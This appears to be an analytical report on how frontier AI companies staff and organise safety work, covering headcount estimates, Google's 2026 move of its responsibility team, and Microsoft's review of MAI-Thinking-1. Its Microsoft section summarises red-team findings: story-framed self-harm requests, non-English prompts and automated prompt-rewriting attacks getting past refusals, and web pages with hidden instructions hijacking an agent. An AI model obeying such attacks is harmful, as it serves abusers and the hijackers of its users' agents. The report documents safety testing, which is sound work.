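When reporting staff numbers, companies could borrow from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for research statistics, which separates FTEs from headcounts and employees from outside contributors. An entry for the invented company's incident-response team might read: "15 FTEs on frontier models by timesheet, all employees, from a team of 600; reports to the head of security; can isolate a compromised system but cannot delay a release." The company could add its replacement estimate of 40 if it labelled the figure as an estimate.

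Computing power belongs on the list because even a large alignment team can't do much without enough chips to run experiments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, Anthropic proposed that labs report how they allocate computing power and said that outside evaluators would monitor such figures. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development computing in one week of July. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic called its estimates conservative and warned that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

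News coverage of the same release shows why the denominator matters. Business Today interpreted a second figure, 12%, as safety's share of the computing used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interpreted it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing, which doesn't measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of computing went to "safety monitoring", a narrower activity than safety work. A percentage is of little use for comparing companies if reporters can't agree on what it measures.

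Dividing shared staff should be manageable for large companies, which already do something similar for tax. Authorities expect a multinational to justify how it charges shared services to its subsidiaries. NERA cites two economists, Biro and Kay, who argued in 1994 that a large, well-resourced organization such as a regulated utility should be able to trace nearly all its costs to particular activities. Joint security work would still be hard to divide, but the company could list it separately instead of estimating a share for safety.

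A stronger objection is that exact staffing numbers could help attackers, for example by revealing that only four people guard the model weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates the question of who should receive information from the question of what developers should disclose. On that basis, companies could publish ranges for the sensitive functions and give exact figures to regulators, perhaps in the private periodic reports that Charnock and colleagues discuss in connection with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

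## Outside estimates of safety staff at the labs

Because the companies don't publish comparable numbers for safety staff, outsiders have tried to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, publications and job advertisements. Estimates for the same company can differ by a factor of three, mostly because they include different people. Most of this work covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and hardly any covers Microsoft or Amazon.

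### Counts of people

The best-known count comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). The labs declined to tell Olson how many people they had working on safety, so she turned to glass.ai, the firm that had earlier estimated the size of Microsoft's AI workforce. It searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees between them, according to the full column, which ran in India in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. At most about 3.4% of those employees therefore worked full time on safety.

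The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373 people, almost a third. Anthropic may not have had the most, though. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had the other 254 between them, so if xAI had fewer than 16, at least one of the other two had more than Anthropic.

Glass.ai's method could overcount or undercount safety staff. The company counted people working on security and users' mental health as well as alignment, and looked for safety staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who are paid to report flaws and usually aren't employees. But a web search misses anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety, and people who guard model weights have good reason not to advertise their work.

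OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing AI risks. That may well be true, but nobody can check it without a number and a definition. Olson suggests that the labs' silence is a sign that safety isn't their priority. This is a weak inference because, as she says, AI companies are secretive about most of what they do.

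One of Olson's examples also complicates the argument that a few hundred people are too few. DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding came from a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000. Olson uses it to show that companies get a lot of attention for small humanitarian projects, but it also shows how much a dozen good researchers can do. A small team might achieve as much in alignment research, but probably not in enforcing usage rules, since the number of abusive accounts grows with the number of customers.

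Stephen McAleese (2025) used a much narrower definition in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which tried to count everyone working on AI safety worldwide, in full-time equivalents (FTEs). He estimated that technical safety research had 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85 out of about 600 worldwide. The UK AI Security Institute had 50, more than any of the three. He also listed 10 governance FTEs each at OpenAI and DeepMind. There is no governance entry for Anthropic, which is almost certainly an omission.

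For each organization, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and the names on its publications, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". At the large labs he counted teams that worked full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This leaves out security staff, the engineers who run safeguards, and researchers who work on safety only some of the time. McAleese acknowledged that there could be many of these researchers.

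Several readers thought the figures were too low. One said that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his 2022 version, and took this as a sign that he had been missing people. This reader suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organizations and changed his model. The old model assumed that each organization grew steadily from one person, while the new one assumes that each had its current number of staff in every year since it was founded. That change would raise the past figures even if he had missed nobody, so the revisions are poor evidence of a large undercount today. The comment about DeepMind is harder to dismiss, although the reader gave no source.

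Anthropic is the only company with a figure under both a narrow and a broad definition:

| Who counts as safety staff at Anthropic | Number | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety and interpretability researchers | 40 FTEs | 2025 | McAleese's guess from public information |
| The same group, if the reader's correction of 50% to 100% is right | 60 to 80 FTEs | 2025 | Extrapolation from past revisions |
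| Anyone found doing safety-related work, including security | 119 people | March 2026 | Glass.ai's web search, in Mint |
| Everyone whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI | More than 119, no figure given | March 2026 | Anthropic's reply, in Mint |

Anthropic's rapid growth explains some of the increase from 40 to 119. If its workforce grew at a steady rate between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it had roughly 2,000 people at the time of McAleese's count and 3,100 at the time of Olson's. If the research teams had grown at the same pace, the 40 would have become about 63. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in definition and search method.

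The safest conclusion about rank is that Anthropic had more full-time safety researchers than OpenAI in 2025. This would be wrong only if McAleese missed most of OpenAI's researchers while counting nearly all of Anthropic's. Anthropic and DeepMind are too close to rank, since the reader's figure of more than 40 would close the gap. DeepMind appears to have fewer safety researchers relative to its size. Even 60 would be 1.5% of 4,000 employees, compared with about 2% at Anthropic on the lower figure, though many DeepMind employees work on science rather than frontier models.

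These counts don't support the idea that large companies have more alignment researchers. They don't show whether large companies have more security or trust and safety staff, because they leave out Google employees outside Google DeepMind.

Outside estimates also go out of date quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. If that was right, a count made before the departures would have been almost twice as high as one made after them.

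### Counts of publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) measures research output instead of staff. Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. A Gemini model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety work over time.

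The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from the period around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. He acknowledged that this was uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and he doubted that publications are much evidence of a lab's commitment to safety. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so a single post could move the raw share for a year by about 17 percentage points.

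Anthropic's decline may not be real. One reader pointed out that Finke had searched Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment blog, and posted a list of 15 missing items, which Claude had compiled. One was a set of fellowship announcements, but most looked like safety research. If Anthropic had published 30 items in a year, 10 of them about safety, adding 15 safety posts would raise the share from a third to more than half. Finke agreed that he would need to redo the analysis.

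DeepMind's share has a different problem, because the lab publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini. Each paper on proteins or weather lowers the safety share without taking anyone off safety work. Finke thought DeepMind's index was still a better guide to how researchers spend their time than the other two companies' blogs, because a blog shows only what a company chooses to promote.

Labs rarely publish the research that improves their frontier models, which is the most damaging problem and one that a better search wouldn't fix. They are more willing to publish safety research, so the published share probably overstates how much of their work is about safety. A lab could raise its share by becoming more secretive about capabilities, which might explain part of OpenAI's improvement. Finke expected labs to publish successful results after about six months. The reader who raised the objection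 said that they mostly don't, and that only private data could answer the question. The reader is probably right, because competitors would gain so much from those results.

Even safety papers are hard to count. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* searched for keywords in preprint titles and checked the companies' websites, but readers still found papers it had missed. The researchers replied that adding these by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. The study also counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", partly because Anthropic had linked to them as a paper, so how a company labels its work can affect its total.

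Finke himself thought graded assessments were much better for this purpose. He recommended the Future of Life Institute's index, whose later editions include *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Publications are least useful for judging safeguards and security, because staff in those areas seldom publish what they do.

### Job postings

Job advertisements are more current than either kind of count. The daily archive described on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* covers Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone can follow changes in their hiring. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of Anthropic's openings in early March 2026 and 7% of OpenAI's. It didn't report a share for safety. Safety jobs would cut across its categories, since an alignment researcher and an abuse investigator work in different departments.

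They also warn against counting job openings as staff. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. A lab that advertises many safety jobs might be expanding its safety work or replacing people who left.

*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous website, does count safety jobs separately. In May 2026 it listed 58 openings in trust and safety at OpenAI, about 9% of the company's total. Denain and Hutcheson's percentages imply about 50 research openings two months earlier. OpenAI may therefore have been looking for more people to enforce its rules than to do research, but the two sources sort jobs differently and the website is a weak source. It also claims that these jobs exist to satisfy government contracts, which a count of job advertisements can't show.

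Estimates can differ widely depending on how job openings are sorted. Denain and Hutcheson counted about 30% of openings at both labs as sales jobs, while *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter, put the share at about 40%. Some of the gap may be due to different dates. Safety is at least as hard to define as sales, so estimates of its share could vary just as much.

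A search of job advertisements for the word "safety" would also pick up public relations roles. OpenAI advertised for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" to help explain its safety efforts to the public, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. Anthropic's advertisements for specialists in severe harms are more informative because they name the exact harm. A spokesperson told Axios for *Help wanted* (2026) that this was necessary to attract the right candidates. Reading a few advertisements like these can reveal more than counting hundreds, since they show which expertise a lab is trying to add.

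Job postings are a poor way to compare Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic. Denain and Hutcheson note that DeepMind's postings reveal little about sales because Google's existing sales staff handle Gemini. Existing Google staff presumably handle some security and enforcement work too, so DeepMind could get more help without advertising any jobs.

### The absence of Microsoft and Amazon

McAleese's list includes projects with only one person and counts five full-time-equivalent staff at Meta, but it has no entry for Microsoft or Amazon. Olson's count also omits both companies. Finke chose companies with well-organized public lists of their research and considered the others less important.

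*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used 1,178 papers on safety and reliability to compare several universities and five companies, including Microsoft but not Amazon. Because it measures papers, it has the same limits as Finke's study as a guide to staffing.

The two companies could still have safety staff despite the missing entries. People who compile such lists tend to start with organizations already known for safety research, and Microsoft's responsible AI staff mostly help product teams. But McAleese found many tiny groups, so he would probably have noticed a team of 30 well-published alignment researchers at either company. The missing entries are therefore weak evidence that neither company had such a team in 2025.

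The Center for AI Policy's figure of 4% for Microsoft is not comparable with Olson's 3.4% for the labs, and their similarity is a coincidence. Both rely on glass.ai, but it counted the safety staff only for Olson, and her figure is a share of all employees, not just those who work on AI.

If Glass.ai ran the same search on Microsoft and Amazon, it would easily find people with "responsible AI" in their job titles, but it would struggle to tell which of thousands of security engineers protect model weights. A security engineer at a lab is more likely to do that work, so the search would probably miss a larger share of the relevant people at Microsoft and Amazon than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

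## Google's changing placement of its AI safety and responsibility teams

A company can change how much its safety staff do for a frontier model by moving them to another division, without hiring or dismissing anyone. In August 2026 Google told about 90 people, whose work includes testing whether Gemini will help users with weapons, that they would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. By headcount this was a big loss for DeepMind, since McAleese estimated in 2025 that the whole lab had only 40 FTEs in technical safety and governance, but Google as a whole lost nobody. Whether Gemini is less well protected depends on whether the team still has access to unfinished models and whether anyone at DeepMind has to act on its findings.

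The decision reversed a 2024 move in which Google brought responsibility staff into DeepMind to be near the models. It did not affect DeepMind's alignment researchers, although DIGITIMES's headline *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) could easily suggest that it did.

### Moves between 2021 and 2024

In February 2021, Google combined its scattered responsible AI teams into a new centre led by Marian Croak, one of its engineering vice presidents. The reorganization followed a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, who had co-led an AI ethics team in Google Research, the company's general research division. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She says that Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. After the reorganization, the responsible AI work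 stayed in Google Research, which also built Google's language models.

DeepMind had its own unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, which co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set up to study the effects of AI and help researchers apply ethical standards, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI.

When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, it kept its responsible AI work in Google Research, under James Manyika (Fortune, 2023). Many of the people who built the largest models now worked in a different division from many of those who studied the models' effects on society. DeepMind was also becoming less separate from the rest of the company. From the start of 2023, Alphabet reported DeepMind's costs as corporate costs instead of including them in "Other Bets", the group's more speculative businesses.

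In January 2024, WIRED reported that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked new projects against the company's published AI Principles. Most of the team's members went to Trust and Safety. The team had been part of global affairs, so Google had already tried placing AI reviewers there before its 2026 move. In February 2024, according to TechCrunch, DeepMind announced an organization called AI Safety and Alignment, made up of its existing safety teams and some new ones.

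The third change came in April, when Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in AI testing. Google would therefore test AI both within DeepMind and as part of Trust and Safety's company-wide work against abuse. Pichai said the moves would make it clearer who was responsible at each level. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming.

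Safety was only part of the reason for this reorganization. Pichai introduced it as a way to improve "velocity and execution", and in the same memo he moved the remaining teams that built large models from Google Research to DeepMind. The responsibility staff moved partly because the model builders did. His argument about closeness may still be right, but Google didn't necessarily choose DeepMind by studying where evaluators work best.

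### The transfer to global affairs

The next large change began on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president, not chief executive, and some employees saw the lesser title as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that three DeepMind engineers expected the lab to be partly absorbed into the rest of Google. One called it "a small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

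A job title is weak evidence of lost independence, and the engineers spoke anonymously about a change that was only days old. Better evidence came three weeks later, when Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving the AI responsibility team to global affairs. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises her article. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. The transfer was planned for early September as part of a wider reorganization.

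The staff feared that their research would be less independent and that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, so they might not ask the right research questions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which drew on the Journal's report. DIGITIMES added a concern that the team would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Some members asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down.

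Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, gave assurances about the team's access, computing power and headcount, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian article that cites the news site Quartz.

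Nearly everything known about the objections comes from the Journal, so the number of articles about them is little extra evidence. The basic facts are still fairly secure, because Woo saw the internal email and Google defended the move without denying it. Nobody has reported how many of the 90 team members objected, so it could have been most of the team or a handful of people on a message board.

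King's assurances address the right issues, but she doesn't seem to have given any public figures for computing power or a deadline for the team to receive each new model. The reported assurances also didn't include a right to delay a launch.

### What has happened since September

Neither Google nor the press appears to have reported anything further about the team, including whether it moved on schedule. Several researchers have left DeepMind since the announcement, but their departures are weak evidence about the transfer.

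Two of them, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They announced their departures in mid-September, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Engels said on 12 September that he had left three weeks earlier, before the Journal's report. Both belonged to the research side, which stayed in DeepMind, and said they were worried about how fast the whole industry was moving. Engels had enjoyed his job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR, the independent evaluator.

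Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over contracts that let the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Kirsch said Google's oversight was not good enough for such settings, partly because the company can hardly monitor a model there after delivering it. Google would have the same difficulty if the responsibility team still worked in DeepMind.

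Meanwhile, Google has sped up its releases. It released four new Gemini models in the months leading up to the end of November, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero". Some of those models presumably needed testing just as the evaluators were changing divisions. A delayed launch or another leak might have been a sign that the move had badly disrupted their work, but a rushed test could also pass without anyone outside Google noticing.

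### Who stayed in DeepMind

News coverage tends to treat "Google's AI safety team" as one group. There are at least five kinds of group, and only one of them is known to have moved:

| Group | Main work | Place after the 2026 reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and AGI safety researchers | Making models pursue what people intend, and detecting when they don't | Google DeepMind |
| AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; studies of chatbots' effects on users | Global affairs |
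| Central Trust and Safety | Rules against abuse of Google's services, and some AI testing | Outside DeepMind, as before |
| Security | Protecting systems and model weights | No reported change |
| Review councils | Approving releases and advising on risky projects | No announced change |

Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was still leading its technical AGI safety teams in September, according to Observer. DeepMind therefore kept the researchers who look for hidden misbehaviour in models, but lost many of the people who test whether a model could help a terrorist. The move would not have changed the number of alignment researchers at DeepMind.

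Trust and Safety had been separate from the responsibility team all along. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) introduced Google's annual account of this work in February. Laurie Richardson signed it as head of Trust and Safety for Google, and King signed as head of responsibility for DeepMind. Google's statement about bringing teams closer together didn't name the teams. If Trust and Safety was one of them, Google has largely undone the division of labour that Pichai set up in 2024.

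None of the accounts of the move mention security staff, who matter to it because DeepMind tightened its security rules in April 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rules for severe risks, calls for stronger protection against misuse risks, including measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Measures against insiders usually reduce the number of employees who can access the model weights. Evaluators in another division could find it harder to get access unless the security team makes an exception for them.

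Google's councils are more confusing because they have similar names but different powers. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's 2026 responsible AI report. Applications that use the models go through other reviews, some run by central experts. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, sits above this process, but the company doesn't describe it as approving individual launches.

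DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams behind them. Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety*, written before the move, lists King and Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, as co-chairs. If King has followed her team to global affairs, either the council now has a co-chair from another division or DeepMind has replaced her. Google doesn't seem to have said which. Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council.

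The April framework's new section on governance was an opportunity to explain how these bodies fit together. The newsletter analysis called that section "thin" and criticised the framework for relying on Google's internal judgement with little external accountability. Four months later, Google moved the evaluators whose results inform that judgement.

### Evaluators next to model builders

The best reason to put evaluators beside the engineers building a model is that evaluators need to know what the engineers are doing. Engineers add training data, tools and new skills throughout development, and evaluators who hear about a change late may run the wrong test.

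Suppose engineers decide in March to teach a model to interpret photographs of laboratory equipment, and plan to release it in June. DeepMind's chemists need eight weeks to design and grade a test of whether this would help an amateur make a weapon. If they hear about the plan over lunch in March, they can finish in May. If they first hear about it at the launch review at the end of May, they must use their old text-only test or ask for a delay. Even with the old test, Google could truthfully say that it had tested the model for chemical risks before launch. This example is invented, but the team's members feared this kind of problem when they said they might not know which questions to ask.

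Evaluators also need help from engineers. A low score may mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. To tell which, they may need a version that doesn't refuse requests, more computing power, or an explanation of why the model keeps failing at a task. An engineer in the same division has more reason to help than one who has to meet a launch deadline for a different manager.

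Working close to developers also lets evaluators influence a model before it is finished. In July, weeks before the reorganization, King told Axios that Google ran evaluations throughout development and would not launch a model that reached a critical capability level without suitable protections (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). A DeepMind job advertisement, *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)*, is for a chemist who would work with research engineers on protections against chemical risks. The chemist would also study the risks of combining general models with specialist ones such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Much of this work is easier in the building where both kinds of model are made.

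The refused transfers are the best evidence for this argument in Google's record. People who knew the work well wanted to stay near the models, and some would apparently have changed jobs to do so. They may also have had other motives, since DeepMind has more prestige among researchers than a policy division does, and Nolan found that many employees were upset about losing their separate identity. The concern about access was also a prediction, and nobody outside Google knows whether it came true.

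The researchers who run the psychological studies mostly need to see how people use a chatbot, which they can learn after its release, so moving them could do less harm than moving the chemists. But the move didn't necessarily bring them closer to the product they study. According to the memo by Pichai and Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu's new job includes the Gemini app as well as the models, so both halves of the responsibility team have left the division that makes what they study.

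### Evaluators outside the AI division

Safety staff who work alongside developers may also find it hard to tell them to stop, because they share a boss and often friends. Banks keep risk managers out of trading teams for much the same reason. In August 2026 that shared boss was under heavy pressure to ship. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, by Nolan's count, and Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". An evaluator who wanted another month of tests would have had to ask a division that was already late, and she might have settled for two weeks if the same executive also decided her bonus.

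Gebru's departure supports this argument. Her team worked in the same division as the people who built language models, but that did not protect her when she wrote about the models' risks. Her departure is a reason to doubt that sharing a division with the builders gives critics much influence over them, though it is only one case and the dispute was about a publication, not a launch.

Alex Turner had a similar experience. He worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years and spent months trying to stop Google's Pentagon deal, including by seeking support from Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign. It did, and he resigned in June. The decision was above DeepMind's level, so a safety researcher there had little power over it. Google says employees can raise ethical concerns through its internal channels and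 that it forbids retaliation against those who do, but using these channels may not change a decision.

Evaluators in global affairs are freer from Gemini's deadlines, but their division has its own interest in what they find. The organization that lobbies governments about AI rules would also employ the people who might discover that Gemini can help someone make a nerve agent. That could give it a reason to delay such a finding, understate it, or steer the team towards questions less likely to produce unwelcome answers. This is probably why the staff worried about independence, though the reports don't say so explicitly.

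Policy staff can also have reasons to be more careful than engineers. They have to face regulators if Google promises to test for a risk and then misses it, so they may be quicker to support a delay. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how likely regulators are to find out. A division that expects outside scrutiny has more reason to want accurate results than one that expects to control what the public hears.

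Consistency is a better argument for the move. Google puts AI into search, email, phones and cloud services, and a central team can apply the same standard to all of them. It can also notice when a problem in one product is likely to appear in another. Evaluators inside DeepMind might know Gemini well but never see what a product team has built with it. Google may have had this in mind when it said the move would strengthen the teams' influence on products as well as models. But the argument applies much more to finished products than to the weapons tests, which check what the underlying model can do before any product uses it. The 2024 arrangement already allowed for this difference by keeping one group near the models and another at the centre.

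Google has never said publicly what was wrong with that arrangement. It wanted responsibility staff closer to the models in 2024, but less than two and a half years later, in 2026, it wanted them closer to each other. The company may have found that the two groups duplicated work or gave product teams conflicting advice, which would be a reasonable basis for merging them. It may also have been reorganizing after a change of leadership. One of the engineers told Nolan that Google usually responds with a huge reorganization when something is doing badly.

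On this record, the case for keeping evaluators close to unreleased models is stronger than the case for placing them in global affairs. Moving them away from the models fairly directly reduces their access, while they gain independence only if that lobbying division is a more neutral employer than the AI division. A company that wanted independence above all could have had its evaluators report to a board committee. Google already has a council that includes Alphabet directors, so it wouldn't need to create a new institution.

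Google could also solve much of the access problem without moving anyone back. Outside bodies such as METR test models by agreement with developers, though they belong to none of the developers' divisions. A written rule could give the responsibility team every major version of a model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, and a minimum number of weeks for testing before launch. The team would still miss the news its members used to hear informally from colleagues, but it would no longer be surprised just before a launch.

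The evaluators' influence would then depend mostly on the Launch Review forum, which remains in DeepMind. The job advertisement for the chemist mentions briefing executives and influencing "Go/No-Go" decisions, which suggests that evaluators advise but don't make the decisions. The change of division may not matter much if the forum needs the team's results before it can approve a model. Otherwise, the evaluators have to persuade executives in a division where they no longer work.

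## How Microsoft and Amazon check their own frontier models

Microsoft has published a lot about who reviews its AI products. But when it introduced its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026, the scope of the release excluded structured tests of whether the model could help with severe harms. Amazon has published such tests for at least two of its Nova models, with outside evaluators, but has said less publicly about who acts on the results. At both companies, central staff found or tested things the model team might have missed, so some shared staff work on frontier models.

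### Microsoft's central reviewers

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Uses review programme. A product needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft says the programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, is an example of how Microsoft divides safety work between central staff and product teams. Two central teams, the Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team, identified the main risks, including web pages with hidden instructions that hijack the agent. The product team then ran the evaluations and made Cowork ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission.

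This process suits products with a specific purpose. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which could foreseeably be used for almost anything, so Microsoft has a separate framework for severe risks.

The Responsible AI Council meets quarterly to oversee the whole programme. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, and its members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Their seniority gives the council enough authority to stop a product, but many of them are also responsible for shipping products.

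### MAI-Thinking-1 from training to release

Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division, built MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch. It began its safety work by filtering the training data with "Microsoft-approved safety classifiers", according to its *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains that the developers trained the model for safety and ability in the same process, and counted both harmful answers and needless refusals as defects.

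The model team also ran the first round of attacks. Its safety researchers and hired annotators tried more than 2,170 scenarios, each five to ten conversational turns long, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Asking for self-harm content as part of a story repeatedly worked, so the team added examples of this tactic to the training data. In the categories the team most wanted to fix, attacks succeeded about 22% less often against the final candidate than before the fixes. If that is a relative fall, rather than a fall in percentage points, attacks still succeeded nearly four-fifths as often as before.

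The AI Red Team and outside vendors then tested the model independently. They found that it gave answers in Yoruba, Burmese and several other languages that it reliably refused to give in English, the language the model team had mostly tested in. They also found that it was vulnerable to automated attacks that keep rewriting a prompt until it works. Microsoft AI used both findings to make new training data and says this fixed much of the problem. This is good evidence for the large-company approach, because people outside the AI division found a serious gap and the division acted on it.

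The finished model was about as hard to trick as its rivals. Simple attacks worked 4.4% of the time and adaptive ones 26.8%, compared with 5.7% and 26.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rivals' results included their providers' safety filters, so the comparison may be unfair to Microsoft.

Oddly, the model team did not include tool-using agents in its own red teaming, although Microsoft promotes the model for agentic coding. Microsoft later said its developers had focused on agentic risks, among others, and it gave the model to a small group of customers before opening a public preview in August. Microsoft may have tested tool use in that period, or the AI Red Team may have done so earlier.

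### The tests outside Microsoft's scope

The larger omission is an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft AI compared how MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 respond to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and MAI-Thinking-1 did particularly well. But that comparison measures whether the models refuse, not what they could help someone do if they complied, and more than a quarter of adaptive attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 got past its refusals.

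Microsoft has a procedure for testing the ability behind the refusals. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has no thresholds for its two additions, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so testers have no published standard for rating a model on them. For the other three, the procedure is:

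1. Staff run general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, science and software engineering. They do this during and after the first stage of training, after later training, and before deployment.
2. If the model shows frontier capabilities, specialists test it for the dangerous ones. They try to bring out its full ability, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools.
3. They rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical.
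4. A high or critical rating requires further review and protections, followed by another test. If Microsoft can't bring the risk down to medium, it has to pause development and deployment.

MAI-Thinking-1 may never have entered this procedure. Microsoft promises the first step for any model that is covered by frontier rules in laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and these laws mostly define such models by the computing used to train them. A common estimate multiplies the active parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six:

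6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. The compute estimate for MAI-Thinking-1 leaves out reinforcement learning, which would have had to add more than about 43% to take the model over the EU threshold. The model was therefore probably below both thresholds when reinforcement learning began, and it may have stayed below them.

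That would make the omission consistent with Microsoft's rules, but it also exposes a weakness in them, because the amount of computing is a poor guide to a model's ability when developers keep getting more out of the same amount. Microsoft AI describes the model as competitive with Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks, and its strengths are mathematics and coding, two of the abilities the framework treats as early signs of danger.

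Microsoft could reply that the added danger is small if customers can already buy Sonnet 4.6. The framework allows evaluators to consider what a model adds to existing tools. This is a reasonable argument for a lower rating, but it would be more convincing in a published assessment.

Microsoft also promises to publish the risk classification of models under the framework. The June version of Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* doesn't include a classification. It refers readers to the technical report for safety, and in place of an acceptable-use policy it has a note that the provider has not supplied the information.

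### Microsoft's tests of a cyber model

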